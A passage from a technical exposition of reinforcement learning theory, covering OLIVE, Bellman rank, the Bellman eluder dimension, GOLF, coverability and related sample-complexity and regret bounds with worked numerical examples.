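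If the test fails, the policy π_f has reached states where at least one function is wrong, and the learner uses those states to test all the others. Each g would take its own greedy action at step h, so running a separate batch for each function would require far too many episodes. Taking a random action at step h lets the learner test every function on the same batch. With four actions, the random action matches g's greedy action in about a quarter of the episodes, and OLIVE gives each of these a weight of 4 to compensate.

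A wrong function such as k can pass its own test. This is harmless because a function whose errors cancel along its own path still predicts its policy's value correctly. If it is also the most optimistic remaining function, its policy is optimal.

### Each elimination adds a dimension

Suppose for now that all estimates are exact and φ = 0. Then, after any round at step h that uses data from f₁, every survivor g satisfies the linear constraint ⟨νₕ(f₁), ξₕ(g)⟩ = 0.

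In an example with two states, X and Y, each function is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its errors in X and Y. Suppose the policy of f₁ reaches each state with probability 0.5, and f₁ has errors of 0.4 in X and 0.2 in Y. Its average error is 0.3, so it fails its test. Only functions with errors of equal size and opposite sign survive, and these lie on a line through the origin.

Suppose the next optimistic function f₂ has errors 0.2 in X and −0.2 in Y, and its policy reaches X with probability 0.8. Its average error is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it fails too. The new constraint is that 0.8 times the error in X plus 0.2 times the error in Y equals zero. The only point on the line that satisfies it is the origin, so every remaining function is correct in both states and no further round can occur at this step.

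In general, a function f that triggers a new round satisfies ⟨νₕ(f), ξₕ(f)⟩ ≠ 0, although ξₕ(f) has inner product zero with all the earlier data vectors. If νₕ(f) were a linear combination of those vectors, ⟨νₕ(f), ξₕ(f)⟩ would be zero as well. Each round therefore adds a linearly independent vector. An M-dimensional space contains at most M linearly independent vectors, so there are at most M rounds per step and HM in total.

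### The volume argument

With noisy estimates, the surviving candidates fill a strip instead of a line. A new data vector that points in almost the same direction as an earlier one can still trigger a round, so linear independence no longer limits the number of rounds to M. Jiang and colleagues instead track a volume, using Todd's 1982 result about ellipsoids.

The proof encloses the vectors ξₕ(g) of the surviving functions in an ellipsoid centred on the origin. After a round with data vector ν, every survivor lies in the strip |⟨ν, ξₕ(g)⟩| ≤ 2φ, where one φ is the threshold and the other allows for estimation error. But the function that triggered the round had an average error of at least ε/(2H), which equals 6√M φ. The old ellipsoid therefore extended at least 3√M times as far in the direction ν as the new strip does.

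In two dimensions, we can rescale the ellipse to a circle of radius 1. The strip's half-width is then at most 0.24. The smallest ellipse that contains the part of the circle inside the strip has half-axes of 0.33 and 1.37. It is longer than the circle because it has to reach the corners of the slice, but its area is only 46% of the circle's. In higher dimensions, cutting the width to a fraction 1/√M doesn't reduce the volume, because the stretching in the other directions cancels the cut. This is why the threshold φ has √M in its denominator. With the extra factor of 3, each round leaves at most 3/5 of the volume in any dimension.

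The volume cannot shrink forever, since no constraint ever excludes very short vectors. Comparing the first ellipsoid with the smallest possible one gives

number of rounds at step h ≤ M log( ζ/(2φ) ) / log(5/3).

For M = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 2√M, this is 184 rounds per step, or about 1,840 in total, compared with 100 in the noiseless case. The proof of the elliptical potential lemma for linear bandits uses the same kind of argument.

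### How many episodes OLIVE needs

With probability at least 1 − δ, OLIVE outputs a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

M²H³A log(|F|/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms of the other quantities. There are about HM rounds. Estimating an average error to within φ takes about 1/φ² usable episodes, or H²M/ε² up to a constant. Only one episode in A is usable for any given function, and the union bound over F adds the logarithm.

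For M = 10, H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4 × 10⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The constants are large, so with 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the theorem's settings require about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ episodes per round and up to 6.5 × 10¹³ in total.

The bound is more useful for long horizons. Taking random actions and evaluating every policy on the episodes whose actions match its choices requires about Aᴴ/ε² episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At H = 10 that is 10⁸, not much more than OLIVE's 4 × 10⁷. At H = 20 it is 10¹⁴, while OLIVE's figure rises only to 3.2 × 10⁸.

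Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order MHA/ε². Their construction embeds about HM bandit problems, each with A arms, in one tabular MDP. In each episode the learner reaches at most one of these bandits, chosen at random, and choosing that bandit's best arm raises the chance of a final reward of 1. A good policy must choose the best arm in most of the bandits, and finding the best arm in each takes on the order of A/ε² visits.

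For the same example, the lower bound is 40,000 episodes, so the upper bound is 1,000 times larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a tabular problem, the factor log|F| widens the gap further because it is at least of order HM. Jiang and colleagues left the best possible rate open. In a contextual bandit, where M = H = 1, OLIVE has the optimal rate of A log|F|/ε².

For problems with few hidden states, the bound also improved on that of an earlier algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which needed deterministic transitions and about MH⁶A²/ε³ episodes, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ in the example. However, the earlier bound grows more slowly with M.

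The learner doesn't have to know M. It can guess 2, 4, 8 and so on, moving to the next guess if OLIVE exceeds the maximum number of rounds for the current one. The class doesn't have to contain Q⋆ exactly either. If some function in F has average errors of at most θ under every greedy policy in the class, OLIVE with a slightly higher threshold competes with that function's policy, at an extra loss of at most 8H√M θ. When M = H = 10, this bound is about 250θ, so θ has to be below 0.0004 to keep it under 0.1.

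### Shrinking the set without completeness

The functions that OLIVE has not eliminated form a confidence set, and the threshold φ corresponds to the radius β. About n/A of the n episodes in a round are usable for each function, so an average error of φ amounts to a total squared error of nφ²/A. With the paper's settings, this total equals 32 times a logarithm of order log(|F|/δ). Like β, it depends on the size of the class and not on the accuracy ε. A larger n makes the test stricter.

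The bandit loop can shrink its confidence set after every observation, whereas OLIVE keeps its set fixed for a whole batch of episodes and then shrinks it all at once. The Bellman rank limits how many times OLIVE can shrink the set before the most optimistic remaining candidate passes its test.

OLIVE does not need completeness because it tests average errors instead of squared errors. Suppose that an action gives no reward and leads to X or Y with equal probability. Under Q⋆, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, so the action is worth 0.5. The error of Q⋆ is 0.5 or −0.5 on each observed transition, so its average error is zero but its average squared error is 0.25. A wrong function that values both X and Y at 0.5 and the action at 0.4 always has an error of size 0.1, so its average squared error is only 0.01. Comparing squared errors at this step would therefore favour the wrong function, whereas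 comparing average errors correctly favours Q⋆.

GOLF, which does use squared errors, corrects for this by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in its second class G achieves on the same targets. The correction works only if G contains the right comparison function, which completeness guarantees.

In return, completeness lets GOLF use its data more efficiently. Jin and colleagues compare the two algorithms in their variant, which needs no random actions and where d is the Bellman eluder dimension. OLIVE needs on the order of H³d² log|F|/ε² episodes, and GOLF needs H²d log|F|/ε². These bounds omit other logarithmic factors, and covering numbers replace |F| for infinite classes. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10⁷ and 10⁵ before logarithms.

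### Why OLIVE's regret is not sublinear

OLIVE finds a good policy without optimizing the reward it collects while searching. For a fixed ε, its regret can grow linearly in T, and the conversion from sample complexity to regret described earlier improves this only to order T^(2/3).

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation*, identify two features of OLIVE that prevent √T regret. OLIVE uses the same fine accuracy for every elimination, even when the policy that collects the data is very poor and each of its episodes adds a lot of regret. The random action at step h can also add a lot of regret, since one bad action may spoil the rest of the episode.

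Their algorithm, AVE, changes both features and achieves regret of order √T for large T, with a factor polynomial in H, A, M, ζ and log|F|. It still does not need completeness, but it assumes that F contains every function formed by combining its members' parts for different steps.

AVE tests the optimistic function at an accuracy of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. It therefore detects a large error after a few episodes, and eliminates other functions only at roughly the accuracy of the test that detected it. A data vector in almost the same direction can return later with a smaller error, but an adapted volume argument still bounds the number of rounds by a polynomial in M and H.

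Instead of taking a random action, AVE draws a function from a distribution over the surviving functions and takes its greedy action. At the last step, this is a contextual bandit problem. AVE first removes the functions whose actions earn clearly less than the current policy's, then chooses the distribution so that every remaining function's action comes up often enough for a reliable estimate.

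At earlier steps, the value of an action also depends on what the learner does afterwards, so AVE checks whether the surviving functions predict their later rewards correctly on average. If they do not, it uses binary search to find a single function with a large Bellman error at a later step and does the elimination there instead. Each move is to a later step, so AVE reaches the contextual bandit at step H after at most H − 1 moves.

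## Bellman eluder dimension

The Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are each small on some problems where the other is large. Nonlinear functions can have a small eluder dimension and a large Bellman rank. One example is a bandit whose actions are the directions in a plane. Each candidate has a preferred direction and predicts a mean reward of σ(cos α) at an angle of α from it, where σ is the sigmoid. The slope of σ stays between 0.197 and 0.25 for inputs from −1 to 1, so the bound on the eluder dimension is only about 1.6 times that for a linear class with two features. If σ were linear, every row of the error matrix would be a mixture of the sine and cosine of the direction played, and the rank would be 2. Because σ is curved, the rows also contain sines and cosines of ever larger multiples of the angle, and the rank grows without limit as the class gains candidates. Kernel problems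 can also have an infinite rank, because they may have infinitely many features.

Conversely, problems with rich observations can have a small Bellman rank and a large eluder dimension. The robot in a building with 100 rooms has a Bellman rank of at most 100. Suppose that its function class contains Q⋆ and, for each of a million camera images, one function that overvalues that image and agrees with Q⋆ elsewhere. For every image, two functions in the class then differ on that image and agree on all the others, so the eluder dimension is a million.

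Jin and colleagues cover both kinds of problem by applying the eluder dimension to Bellman errors instead of Q-functions, and by replacing single decisions in its definition with distributions over states and actions.

### Independence between distributions

Take a class Φ of functions and a list of probability distributions μ₁, …, μₙ over their inputs. A new distribution ν is ε-independent of the list if some function φ in Φ has

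√( Σ ( E_μᵢ[φ] )² ) ≤ ε, summed over i = 1, …, n, and yet |E_ν[φ]| > ε.

The witness is now a single function that is close to zero on the earlier distributions, whereas the ordinary eluder dimension uses two functions that are close to each other. Bellman errors are compared with zero because the Bellman error of Q⋆ is zero everywhere. The definition also uses average errors, which a learner can estimate even if it never sees the same state twice.

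The *distributional eluder dimension* of Φ over a family of distributions is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in the family in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each is ε′-independent of those before it. If the family is the set of point masses and Φ is the set of differences between functions in a class, this is the ordinary eluder dimension of that class.

The functions f, g and k from the previous section, with their Bellman errors in states X and Y, give a sequence of length 3 at ε′ = 0.12. The table lists each witness's average errors.

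| New distribution | Witness | Data from π_g | Data from π_k | Data from π_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_g | g | 0.3 | | |
| π_k | f | 0.075 | 0.15 | |
| π_f | k | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

In each row, the last entry exceeds 0.12 in size and the earlier entries have a combined size of at most 0.1. The sequence has three distributions, although the error matrix has rank 2. Exact independence would allow only two, but with a tolerance, a third can count when it is nearly a mixture of the others.

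The Bellman eluder dimension of F at tolerance ε is the maximum over steps h of the distributional eluder dimension of the Bellman errors fₕ − Bₕfₕ₊₁ for f in F. It also depends on the family of distributions used, and Jin and colleagues use two. The policy family contains the distributions over state-action pairs at step h that the greedy policies of functions in F produce. The point family contains every point mass on a state-action pair. A problem counts as easy if the dimension is small for either family.

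In a bandit, the Bellman error of f is f − f⋆. The point family therefore gives the variant of the eluder dimension that Li and colleagues use, in which one function in each witness pair is f⋆.

Neither family always gives the smaller dimension. For example, if F contains m functions, each wrong about a different state that no policy can reach, all m states add to the dimension under the point family but not under the policy family.

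For the opposite case, suppose that each episode has one step and starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and that all rewards are zero. Candidate i predicts 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and adds 0.5 to both for action i, so its greedy policy plays action i. The errors of 1 and −1 cancel on average, so candidate i has an average error of 0.5 on its own data and 0 on the other candidates' data. With m candidates, the policy family therefore gives a dimension of m. The error at each point, however, is between 0.5 and 1.5 in size. Any nine earlier points have a combined error of at least 1.5, and the error at a new point can't exceed that, so the point family gives a dimension of at most 9.

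### Q-type and V-type

The Bellman error has two versions, which differ in how the action at step h is chosen. In the Q-type version, the policy that collects the data chooses it. In the V-type version, the learner follows that policy only until it reaches the state at step h, then takes the greedy action under the function being tested. The original Bellman rank is V-type. The two versions agree when a function is tested on data from its own greedy policy, but they can differ greatly otherwise.

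Suppose the robot is in one room, where it sees one of four equally likely images and turns left or right. Both actions have a mean reward of 0.5. Besides the true function, F contains four wrong candidates, each predicting 0.6 for one action and 0.4 for the other.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 prefers | left | left | left | left |
| Candidate 2 prefers | left | right | left | right |
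| Candidate 3 prefers | left | left | right | right |
| Candidate 4 prefers | left | right | right | left |

Any two candidates prefer the same action for exactly two images. On data from candidate 2's policy, candidate 1 is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, so the errors cancel and its Q-type error is zero. Each candidate has a nonzero error only on its own data, so the Q-type dimension is 4. With 1,024 images, the same pattern allows 1,024 candidates and gives a Q-type dimension of 1,024. The V-type error is evaluated at each candidate's own preferred action, where every wrong candidate is 0.1 too high whichever policy collected the data. The V-type dimension is therefore 1 for any number of images.

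The Q-type version suits linear functions better. If the Bellman errors at a step are linear in d features, their average over any distribution is linear in the average features, so the Q-type rank is at most d. The V-type version evaluates each candidate's error at its greedy action, and maximising over actions is not linear. For example, if rewards are zero and one of two actions has a zero feature vector while the other has feature vector x, the candidate's error at its greedy action is max(⟨θ, x⟩, 0). This is a ReLU unit, and the eluder dimension of ReLU units can be exponential in the number of features.

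The V-type version also needs more episodes, by a factor of the number of actions A, because it uses OLIVE's random action at step h. Linear-quadratic control has a small rank in both versions, but only the Q-type bounds apply to it because its actions are continuous.

### What the dimension covers

If a problem has Bellman rank M, its Bellman eluder dimension over the policy family is at most of order M log(1 + ζ/ε), where ζ bounds the norms of the vectors in the definition of Bellman rank. The average Bellman error is an inner product of two vectors with M entries, so the determinant argument for linear functions applies with the data policy's vector as the feature vector. The logarithm can matter in practice. For M = 10, ζ = 2√10 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the proof by Jin and colleagues gives an upper bound of 410 on the dimension.

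If F is complete, the Bellman eluder dimension over the point family at step h is at most the eluder dimension of Fₕ. Completeness means that Bₕfₕ₊₁ is in Fₕ, so each Bellman error fₕ − Bₕfₕ₊₁ is the difference between two members of Fₕ. Any witness for the Bellman eluder dimension is therefore also a witness for the eluder dimension of Fₕ.

The Bellman eluder dimension can be small even when the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are both arbitrarily large. Consider a bandit with m arms that always give zero reward. The class F contains the true function, which is zero, and m candidates, where candidate i predicts 2 for arm i and 1 for every other arm. Halving the predictions would put them between 0 and 1 without changing the argument. The Bellman rank is m, because the error matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The eluder dimension is at least m − 1, because candidates i and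 j make the same prediction for every arm except arms i and j.

But every wrong candidate overestimates every arm by at least 1. After k earlier arms its combined error is at least √k, and a further arm is surprising only if this error is below 2, so no sequence can have more than four arms. This is within the bound of 5 that Jin and colleagues state. One noiseless play of any arm eliminates all the wrong candidates. The eluder dimension is large because it counts disagreements between wrong candidates, which do not matter once the learner has ruled them all out.

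Jin and colleagues also give a more natural example, the kernel reactive POMDP. The learner sees only observations of a hidden state, Q⋆ depends only on the current observation, and the hidden state's transitions are linear in possibly infinitely many features. The eluder dimension gives no useful bound because the set of observations is large, and the Bellman rank gives none because there can be infinitely many features. The V-type Bellman eluder dimension is still small whenever the information gain of the hidden features is small.

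### GOLF's confidence set

GOLF, short for Global Optimism based on Local Fitting, runs the confidence-set loop with Q-functions as the candidates.

For a candidate f, a transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r has the target r + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′). Let Lₕ(g, f) be the total squared error of a function g against f's targets at step h. The candidate f stays in the set if, at every step,

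Lₕ(fₕ, f) ≤ inf Lₕ(g, f) + β, where the infimum is over all g in the second class Gₕ.

The infimum removes the variance of the targets. At a given state-action pair, the expected squared error of fₕ is its squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. This variance depends on fₕ₊₁, so without the infimum the test would favour candidates that predict nearly the same value in every next state.

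In the previous section's example, Q⋆ had an average squared error of 0.25, while a wrong candidate had only 0.01. The targets of Q⋆ are 1 or 0 with equal probability, and no constant prediction fits them better on average than its own prediction of 0.5, so its excess after the subtraction is zero. The wrong candidate predicts 0.4, but its targets are always 0.5, so its excess is still 0.01 per visit. With β = 10, the wrong candidate leaves the set after about 1,000 visits.

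This works only if Gₕ contains a function that predicts 0.5, the value of Bₕfₕ₊₁ for the wrong candidate. If the closest function in Gₕ predicted 0.4, the wrong candidate would have no excess and would always stay in the confidence set.

Completeness therefore makes the set shrink. Q⋆ stays in the set even without completeness, because the average of its targets is Q⋆ₕ, so a function in Gₕ can fit them better only by chance. F-LSVI, however, can lose optimism when completeness fails.

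### The regret bound in three steps

Let N be the covering number of F ∪ G at scale 1/T, and set β = c log(NTH/δ) for a large enough constant c. Let d be the smaller of the Q-type Bellman eluder dimensions of the two distribution families at tolerance 1/√T. If F contains Q⋆ and G contains Bₕfₕ₊₁ for every f in F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of GOLF is at most of order H√(dTβ).

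*Optimism.* Q⋆ stays in the confidence set by the same argument as f⋆ in the bandit case, with a union bound over a cover of G. As shown earlier, the regret of episode t is then at most the sum over steps of the average Bellman error of fᵗ, the function GOLF picks, on data from its own policy πₜ.

*Small errors on past data.* For a fixed f, consider how much larger the squared error of fₕ is than that of Bₕfₕ₊₁ on one transition. The mean of this excess is the squared Bellman error, and its variance is at most 36 times its mean. Where f is nearly right, the excess therefore fluctuates little. Let S be the total of the expected squared Bellman errors of f over past episodes. Freedman's inequality, which bounds a random sum in terms of its variance, shows that the total excess is at least S minus terms of order √(Sβ) and β. If f is in the set and Bₕfₕ₊₁ is in Gₕ, the total excess is also at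 most β. Together these bounds make S at most a constant times β. A union bound over a cover of F extends this to fᵗ, which GOLF picks after seeing the data. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the Bellman errors φₜ = fₕᵗ − Bₕfₕ₊₁ᵗ satisfy, up to a constant factor in β,

Σ ( E_μᵢ[φₜ] )² ≤ β, summed over episodes i before t,

where μᵢ is the distribution of πᵢ over state-action pairs at step h.

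*The pigeonhole lemma.* It remains to bound the sum of |E_μₜ[φₜ]|, the errors of each function on its own new data. The counting argument for wide rounds carries over almost word for word. If |E_μₜ[φₜ]| exceeds ω, then μₜ can be ω-dependent on at most β/ω² disjoint groups of earlier distributions, because each group uses up more than ω² of the budget β. Sorting such episodes into bins shows that there are at most (β/ω² + 1)d of them. (The bandit version has 4β instead of β because its witnesses are two members of the set, each at distance up to √β from the fit.) Ranking the errors by size, as in the bandit proof, then gives

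Σ |E_μₜ[φₜ]| ≤ ωT + d + 2√(dβT), summed over episodes t = 1, …, T.

With ω = 1/√T, the last term dominates when T is large. Adding up the H steps gives the theorem.

The short form of this lemma in the main text of the paper has an index slip. Its hypothesis pairs each earlier distribution μᵢ with φᵢ, the function from the same episode, but it should pair each μᵢ with the current episode's function, as the full version in the appendix does. As written, the hypothesis bounds the sum of the squared errors of the φᵢ on their own distributions by β, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would bound the sum of the errors by √(βT) without using the dimension d. GOLF does not guarantee that hypothesis, and d connects the errors on old data to the errors on new data.

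The proof for the point family uses the state-action pairs the learner visited instead of the policies' distributions. Replacing expected errors with realised ones adds a term of order √T per step.

For H = d = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 161,000 after a million episodes if we ignore constants. It falls below the trivial bound of T after about 22,000 episodes.

### What completeness buys

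Converting GOLF's regret bound to sample complexity gives the rate H²d log N/ε² quoted in the previous section. For H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10⁵ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 10⁷ for OLIVE.

The Bellman eluder dimension gives a shorter analysis of OLIVE than the volume argument and shows where the extra factor of Hd comes from. OLIVE eliminates functions until every survivor has an average error of at most ε/(H√d) on each distribution that triggered a round at step h. Over d such distributions, the square root of the sum of a survivor's squared errors is at most ε/H. A function triggers another round only if its average error on its own data exceeds ε/H, so its distribution is ε/H-independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most d times per step. Each of these rounds, at most Hd in total, needs a new batch of about H²d log N/ε² episodes to estimate every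 average error to within ε/(H√d). GOLF instead uses each episode at every step and in every later test, and it limits only the total error over all past data.

GOLF's advantage over OLIVE is smaller in the V-type version. For each step, the learner needs a separate episode with a random action, so one round takes H episodes, and GOLF needs on the order of H³dA log N/ε² episodes. With four actions and the other values unchanged, this is 4 million episodes, compared with 40 million for OLIVE. The random actions also prevent a regret guarantee. Jin and colleagues leave open whether the techniques behind AVE, the √T-regret algorithm for low Bellman rank, could provide one.

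GOLF's efficiency relies on completeness, which OLIVE does not need and which can fail when F is enlarged. Using a second class G helps because the completeness requirement grows only with F, so the designer can enlarge G with no penalty beyond a larger log N.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that completeness holds automatically in some structured problems. If rewards and transitions are linear in a feature map φ⋆, the Bellman operator maps every function to a linear function of φ⋆, so the class of all such linear functions is complete. If the learner does not know φ⋆ but has a set of possible feature maps that includes it, the union of their linear classes is still complete.

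### Later uses of the dimension

Several newer analyses keep GOLF's structure and change one part. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) restates a bound for GOLF with coverability in place of d, and *Eluder dimension* changes the loss to exploit small costs. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) studies algorithms that update a policy and a value function side by side, and uses a version of the dimension with squared Bellman errors.

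Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, replace rewards with preferences. In each round the learner produces two trajectories, one from a new policy and one from an older one, and observes only which a person prefers. The probability that the person prefers one trajectory increases with its total reward minus the other's. The learner draws a Q-function from a posterior instead of maximising over a confidence set. Its Bayesian regret still grows like √T, with a factor that depends on the Bellman eluder dimension.

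The main analysis behind this result assumes that the learner knows the transitions. The suggested remedy, estimating them by counting visits, is impractical when there are many states. The bound is also polynomial in κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference function. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the sigmoid, but the difference in total reward can be as large as H in their setting, and the sigmoid's inverse slope at a difference of 10 is about 22,000.

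#### Uncertain dynamics

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that trains in one environment but must perform well in similar ones. They judge a policy by its value under the worst transition probabilities within a distance σ of the training environment's. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If σ = 0.2 in total variation, the worst case moves probability 0.2 to the bad state, and the action's value falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The robust Bellman operator uses this worst-case average in place of the ordinary one. The robust Bellman eluder dimension is the Bellman eluder dimension computed with the resulting errors.

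The learner never observes worst-case transitions, so it cannot sample the targets GOLF needs. A duality formula solves this by rewriting the worst-case average as an optimisation over two numbers, with an objective that is an average under the training transitions. The two numbers differ for each state-action pair, so the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues learns them as functions of the state and action, with a single regression over all the data, and uses them in a confidence set like GOLF's. Its regret is of order HB√(dT) up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the error in representing the two functions. Here d is the robust dimension and B is the largest size of the dual objective.

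For total variation, after adjusting for the scale of the rewards, the sample complexity is GOLF's multiplied by min(H, 1/σ)². With H = 10, the factor is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 0.1 or below. The ordinary problem is the case σ = 0, so at small σ the factor must be an artifact of the analysis. The rate stated for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, cannot hold for small σ, because it shrinks in proportion to σ² while a lower bound in the same comparison grows like 1/σ².

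The theory also requires that F be complete under the robust operator and that the worst-case transitions lead only to states that the training environment can reach from the same state and action. Without the second condition, the learner could lose reward in states it cannot study, and it can need exponentially many samples.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a neural-network version on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 500. When they changed the pole's length to between a quarter and twice its training value, the robust agent stayed near 500, while the best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. They used three random seeds and chose σ separately for each kind of change. The agent explored by taking occasional random actions, without an optimistic confidence set, so the experiment tested the robust targets but not the exploration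 theory.

#### Several agents

The Bellman eluder dimension does not extend directly to games in which each agent has its own rewards. The value of a state to one agent depends on what the others do, so there is no single Bellman operator whose errors the dimension could measure. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) therefore replaces it with a decoupling coefficient, which measures how strongly Bellman errors on past data limit the errors in predicted value under a new joint policy. The regret bound again grows like √T and does not depend on the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

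## Easy problems these measures miss, and other complexity measures

A small eluder dimension, Bellman rank or Bellman eluder dimension is sufficient for efficient learning, but not necessary. The class of severity thresholds is an example, since its eluder dimension is n even though a doctor only has to treat the most severely ill patient. In some of these problems optimistic algorithms learn faster than the bound suggests, but in others optimism itself is the wrong way to explore.

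### One action that reveals the answer

Suppose a bandit has 1,024 ordinary arms and one extra action, called the test. Under candidate reward function i, arm i gives reward 1, every other arm gives 1/2, and the test gives i/4,096. Rewards have no noise, so playing the test once identifies the true function. A learner that plays the test first and the best arm from then on has total regret below 1.

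An optimistic learner never plays the test, because some surviving candidate always predicts a reward of 1 for one of the arms, while no candidate predicts more than 1/4 for the test. The learner instead tries the arms one by one, and each failure adds 1/2 to its regret and eliminates one candidate. Its regret averages about 256 if every arm is equally likely to be the good one, and reaches 511.5 in the worst case. Thompson sampling also never plays the test, because it plays only actions that are best under some candidate. The eluder dimension is at least 1,023 at any tolerance below 1/2, so it describes the optimistic learner's search accurately but greatly overstates the difficulty of the problem.

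With noisy rewards, one test is not enough, because its mean rewards for neighbouring candidates differ by only 1/4,096. Foster and Rakhlin give a version that works under noise, with ten test actions, one for each binary digit of the best arm's number. A test's mean reward is −1 if its digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, while the ordinary arms have mean rewards between 0 and 1. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, 43 plays of each test determine all ten digits with probability at least 95%. Those 430 plays add at most 860 to the regret, however long the learner continues. An optimistic learner never plays the tests, so it faces an ordinary bandit with 1,024 arms. Its worst-case regret is of order √(AT) for A arms and T rounds, or about 32,000 after a million rounds.

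The confidence set would shrink to the right answer if the learner played the tests, so the problem here is the rule for choosing actions. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that a learner must sometimes deliberately give up reward to gain information, and that the best way to do so depends on the class.

### ReLU rewards

The eluder dimension of a single ReLU unit can be exponential in the number of inputs. Whether the class is actually hard to learn depends on the sign of the unit. If the reward is a small bump at an unknown place, and the actions are the well-separated directions from the earlier construction, the class is an indicator class and every algorithm has to search the actions for the bump.

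Turning the bump upside down gives the reward 1 − max(⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − h), 0), with the whole unit ball as the action set. The differences between functions only change sign, so the eluder dimension is just as large. But the reward is now 1 except in a small region around u, where it falls no lower than 0.9 if h = 0.1. A learner that always plays the centre of the ball has no regret.

Foster and Rakhlin treat the general class 1 − max(⟨θ, x⟩, 0), whose best action may be less obvious. These functions are concave, which rules out isolated peaks. Moving halfway from any action to the best one closes at least half of the gap in reward, so nearby actions give the learner some information about which way to move. Using Lattimore's results on concave rewards, they obtain regret of order √T with a factor polynomial in the number of inputs. Their algorithm does not rely on optimism.

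Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved that finding the best action can take exponentially many rounds even for a one-layer network with noiseless rewards, so their algorithm looks for an approximate local maximum instead. The number of rounds it needs depends on the statistical size of the model class, not on its eluder dimension. This is useful when local maxima are good, but in the bump problem every point in the flat region is a local maximum.

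### Coverability

The eluder dimension measures how far a function class lets the learner generalise. Another reason why learning can be easy is that the environment offers little variety, so that all policies visit much the same states. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure called coverability. Let dₕ^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a. Then

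C = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of the largest ratio dₕ^π(s, a)/μₕ(s, a),

where each μₕ is a distribution over state-action pairs and the largest ratio is over all steps, all pairs and the greedy policies of functions in F. The ratio comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset drawn from μ and needs every policy's states to be well represented in it.

An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

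C = max over h of Σ maxπ dₕ^π(s, a), summed over pairs (s, a).

If every policy reaches each state-action pair with probability at most C times the pair's probability under μ, the same bound holds for the maximum over policies. Since μ sums to 1, these maxima sum to at most C. Choosing μ proportional to the maxima lets C equal their sum. In the Bellman rank example, the policies of f, g and k reached state X with probabilities 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and otherwise reached Y. Leaving actions aside, the maxima are 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so the smallest C is 1.75. The best μ puts probability 4/7 on X and 3/7 on Y.

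In a tabular problem, C is at most SA. Xie and colleagues prove that C does not grow if the learner sees rich observations of the states, provided each observation can come from only one state. It also does not grow if the observations include noise that changes over time but that the learner's actions do not affect, such as traffic passing outside a window. For the robot in a building with 100 rooms and four actions, C is therefore at most 400, even if its camera also records the traffic.

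#### Why unmodified GOLF benefits

If F is complete, GOLF has regret of order H√(CβT log T), where β is of order log(THN/δ) for a class of N functions. The analysis is new, but the algorithm is the one that Jin and colleagues proposed, and it does not take μ or C as input.

Fix a step h. Let dₜ be the distribution of the policy played in episode t, let φₜ be the Bellman error of the function GOLF picked, and let nₜ(s, a) be the sum of d₁(s, a), …, dₜ₋₁(s, a), which is the expected number of earlier visits. Up to a constant, GOLF's confidence set guarantees

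Σ nₜ(s, a) φₜ(s, a)² ≤ β, summed over pairs (s, a).

Jin and colleagues weakened this to a statement about squared averages. Xie and colleagues kept the squares inside the average and split the visits to each pair into two periods.

We count the full error of 1 for each early visit to (s, a), meaning a visit before nₜ(s, a) reaches Cμ(s, a). One episode adds at most Cμ(s, a) to nₜ(s, a), so the expected number of early visits is at most 2Cμ(s, a). Summed over all pairs, this is at most 2C.

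*Later visits.* The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the remaining errors by

√( Σ dₜ²/nₜ ) · √( Σ nₜφₜ² ), where both sums run over episodes and pairs.

The second factor is at most about √(βT). To bound the first, we replace one of its two copies of dₜ(s, a) by the maximum over episodes. These maxima add up to at most C over all pairs. For each pair, the remaining sum of dₜ/nₜ over episodes grows only like log T, by a one-dimensional version of the elliptical potential lemma, so the first factor is at most of order √(C log T). Multiplying the two bounds and summing over the H steps gives the theorem.

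For a contextual bandit, C is at most A, so the bound becomes √(AT log N) up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can improve in general.

### Signed averages against squared errors

Coverability can be small when the Bellman rank and the Bellman eluder dimension are very large. Suppose the earlier robot sees one of 1,024 equally likely pictures before turning left or right, and there are 1,024 wrong candidates. Each turn now leads to a room where the picture stays visible and the robot collects a mean reward of 0.5 without making another choice. The wrong candidates predict 0.6 for one room and 0.4 for the other.

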